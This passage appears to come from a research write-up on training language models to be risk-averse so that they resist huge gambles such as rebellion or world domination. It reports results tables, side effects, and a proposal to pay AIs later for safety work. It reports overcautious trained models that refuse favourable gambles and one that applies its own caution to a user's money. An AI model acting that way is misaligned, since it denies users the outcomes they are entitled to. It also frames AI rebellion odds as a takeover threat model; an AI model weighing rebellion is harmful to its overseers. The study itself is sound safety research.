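According to an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, steering worked better on Llama than on Qwen and Gemma models. A separate reward model scored the CARA agent's reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, though recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it.

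The jump in stakes is less impressive than its size suggests. The target agent values all prizes above about $1,000 almost equally, so when every prize is that large, it takes the option with the best chance of avoiding a bad outcome. A model that always picked the option with the better odds would pass at both $10,000 and 10^77 without having a utility curve. The test still shows whether large prizes lead the model to accept worse odds, which is the main concern when the prize is world domination.

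Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a 70% rate is also too low for a safety measure. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 70% chance of cooperating each time, it would cooperate in all ten only 3% of the time.

The same training had very different effects on other models. Dhoot and colleagues applied the published recipes to four newer models. After training on worked answers, these models chose cautiously at astronomical stakes between 12% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. The range was 12% to 87% after tie training and 4% to 41% after training on preference pairs.

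### Training on a written character

Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of the kind of agent they wanted. It includes the sentence "I am risk-averse, not timid", gives the CARA formula with a coefficient of 0.01, and requires the agent to write out its calculation before choosing. They wrote twelve versions of the description, varying the number of worked examples, whether the traits are statements of identity or procedures, and whether the text lists points on the utility curve.

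The training uses two copies of the same model, a teacher with the character description in its prompt and a student without it. The student answers everyday questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise. For each token the student writes, the researchers compare the probability the student gave it with the probability the teacher would have given it, then adjust the student to bring the two closer. After 500 rounds, the student should behave as if the description were always in its prompt. None of the 960 training questions included listed gambles like those in the main test.

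The next table shows how often each model made the target agent's choice. The original format lists gambles with numerical probabilities at medium, high and astronomical stakes. The altered formats embed the decision in a longer piece of work, require a tool call, replace numbers with words such as "likely", or require the model to divide a budget. "Character" is the version that did best in the original format, and "baseline" is the best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods.

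| | Original: untrained | Original: character | Original: baseline | Altered: untrained | Altered: character | Altered: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

For all four models, the better method depends on the format. In the original format, the baselines score higher on Qwen and the characters score higher on Gemma. The altered formats reverse this. In those formats, the three baselines score only 0.46 to 0.57 on Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 for the characters. On Gemma in the altered formats, preference pairs never beat the character, and worked answers beat it only on the smaller model.

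The Qwen results may reflect calculation more than risk attitude. The original prompt included an instruction to think briefly and return only the label of the chosen option. The altered formats had no such instruction, and on the budget questions the two Qwen students typically wrote about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens. The Qwen models trained on worked answers typically wrote nine tokens and put the whole budget into the gamble. Their training examples put the reasoning in a separate thinking channel, which was off during the tests. These baselines might have done much better with it on.

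Putting the character description in the prompt, without any training, gave scores of 0.85 to 0.88 in the original format on all four models. A prompt can therefore come close to a target if it includes the formula and tells the model to use it, but the effect lasts only while the prompt is in place.

On all four models, training on statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than training on procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…"). Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

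### Caution without calibration

A model that always takes the safest option would do well on most of these tests, so Dhoot and colleagues added questions that an overly cautious model would get wrong. In one set of 64, the target agent would accept the gamble, but an agent with ten times the coefficient would refuse it. The Gemma-4-31B student refused all 64. It also put nothing into the gamble on every budget question, typically answering in two tokens. Its average of 0.75 in the altered formats comes from three perfect scores and one zero.

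The untrained model accepted all 64 gambles when its prompt contained the same character description, so the description did not cause the caution. The student seems to have learned the caution without the calculation that limits it. The Gemma-4-12B student accepted 59% of the favourable gambles, about the same as its teacher, while the two Qwen students accepted at least 97%.

Training can also change how a model describes its own risk attitude more than it changes the model's choices. The best Qwen3.8-27B student agreed with 97% of a set of risk-averse statements, up from 53% before training, but it made the cautious choice in only 39% of the original gambles. This is a reason to be careful with studies that rely partly on such self-descriptions, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues.

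### GPU hours, lives and a user's money

Dhoot and colleagues also tested whether the trained caution about money extended to other resources. Each cell gives the share of choices that fit the target curve for the untrained model, the best character and tie training, in that order:

| | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.74 |
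| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.29 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.19 / 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.23 / 0.57 / 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.23 / 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.26 / 0.81 |

Caution generalized strongly to GPU hours in the Gemma students. This is a small generalization, since the description already mentions computing power along with money. Caution generalized much less to lives saved, and the results were mixed for a user's money.

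Higher scores aren't better in the last two columns. An agent that applied this curve to lives would treat saving 1,000 people and saving a million as almost equally good. With a user's money, it would take a sure $11 over a 10% chance of $100,000. The character description limits the agent's caution to its own resources and tells it to follow the user's preferences when it handles the user's money, so the Gemma-4-31B student's score of 0.26 is closer to the intended behavior than the 0.81 from tie training. The higher score suggests that the tie-trained model applies its own caution to the user's money. A company that used such a model to bid would lose profitable deals.

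### A stronger preference for immediate reward

The most consistent side effect was a greater preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. Qwen3.8-27B chose the immediate reward 33% of the time before training and 68% to 78% after, depending on which of the twelve characters it was trained on. Gemma-4-31B rose from 7% to between 12% and 52%. The rate rose for every character on three of the four models, and for eleven of the twelve on Gemma-4-12B.

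Some of this effect comes from the training method rather than the risk attitude. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the models on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. This raised the rate to 53% on Qwen3.8-27B but had little effect on the Gemma models. General ability hardly changed, with scores on a broad knowledge test staying within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models on average.

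The trained utility curve could also make an agent less patient. With α at 0.01, $500 gives an agent 99.3% of all the utility it can get from money. If it values next year's utility at 99% of this year's, it will take $500 now over any sum next year.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for safety research years later, once people can judge its quality. They calculate that a five-year delay raises the required payment from $394 to about $633, assuming the AI discounts dollars at 10% a year. If it discounts utility at that rate instead, no deferred payment would be large enough, because even a 51% chance of unlimited wealth in five years is worth only 0.32 to it today, compared with 0.5 for an immediate rebellion.
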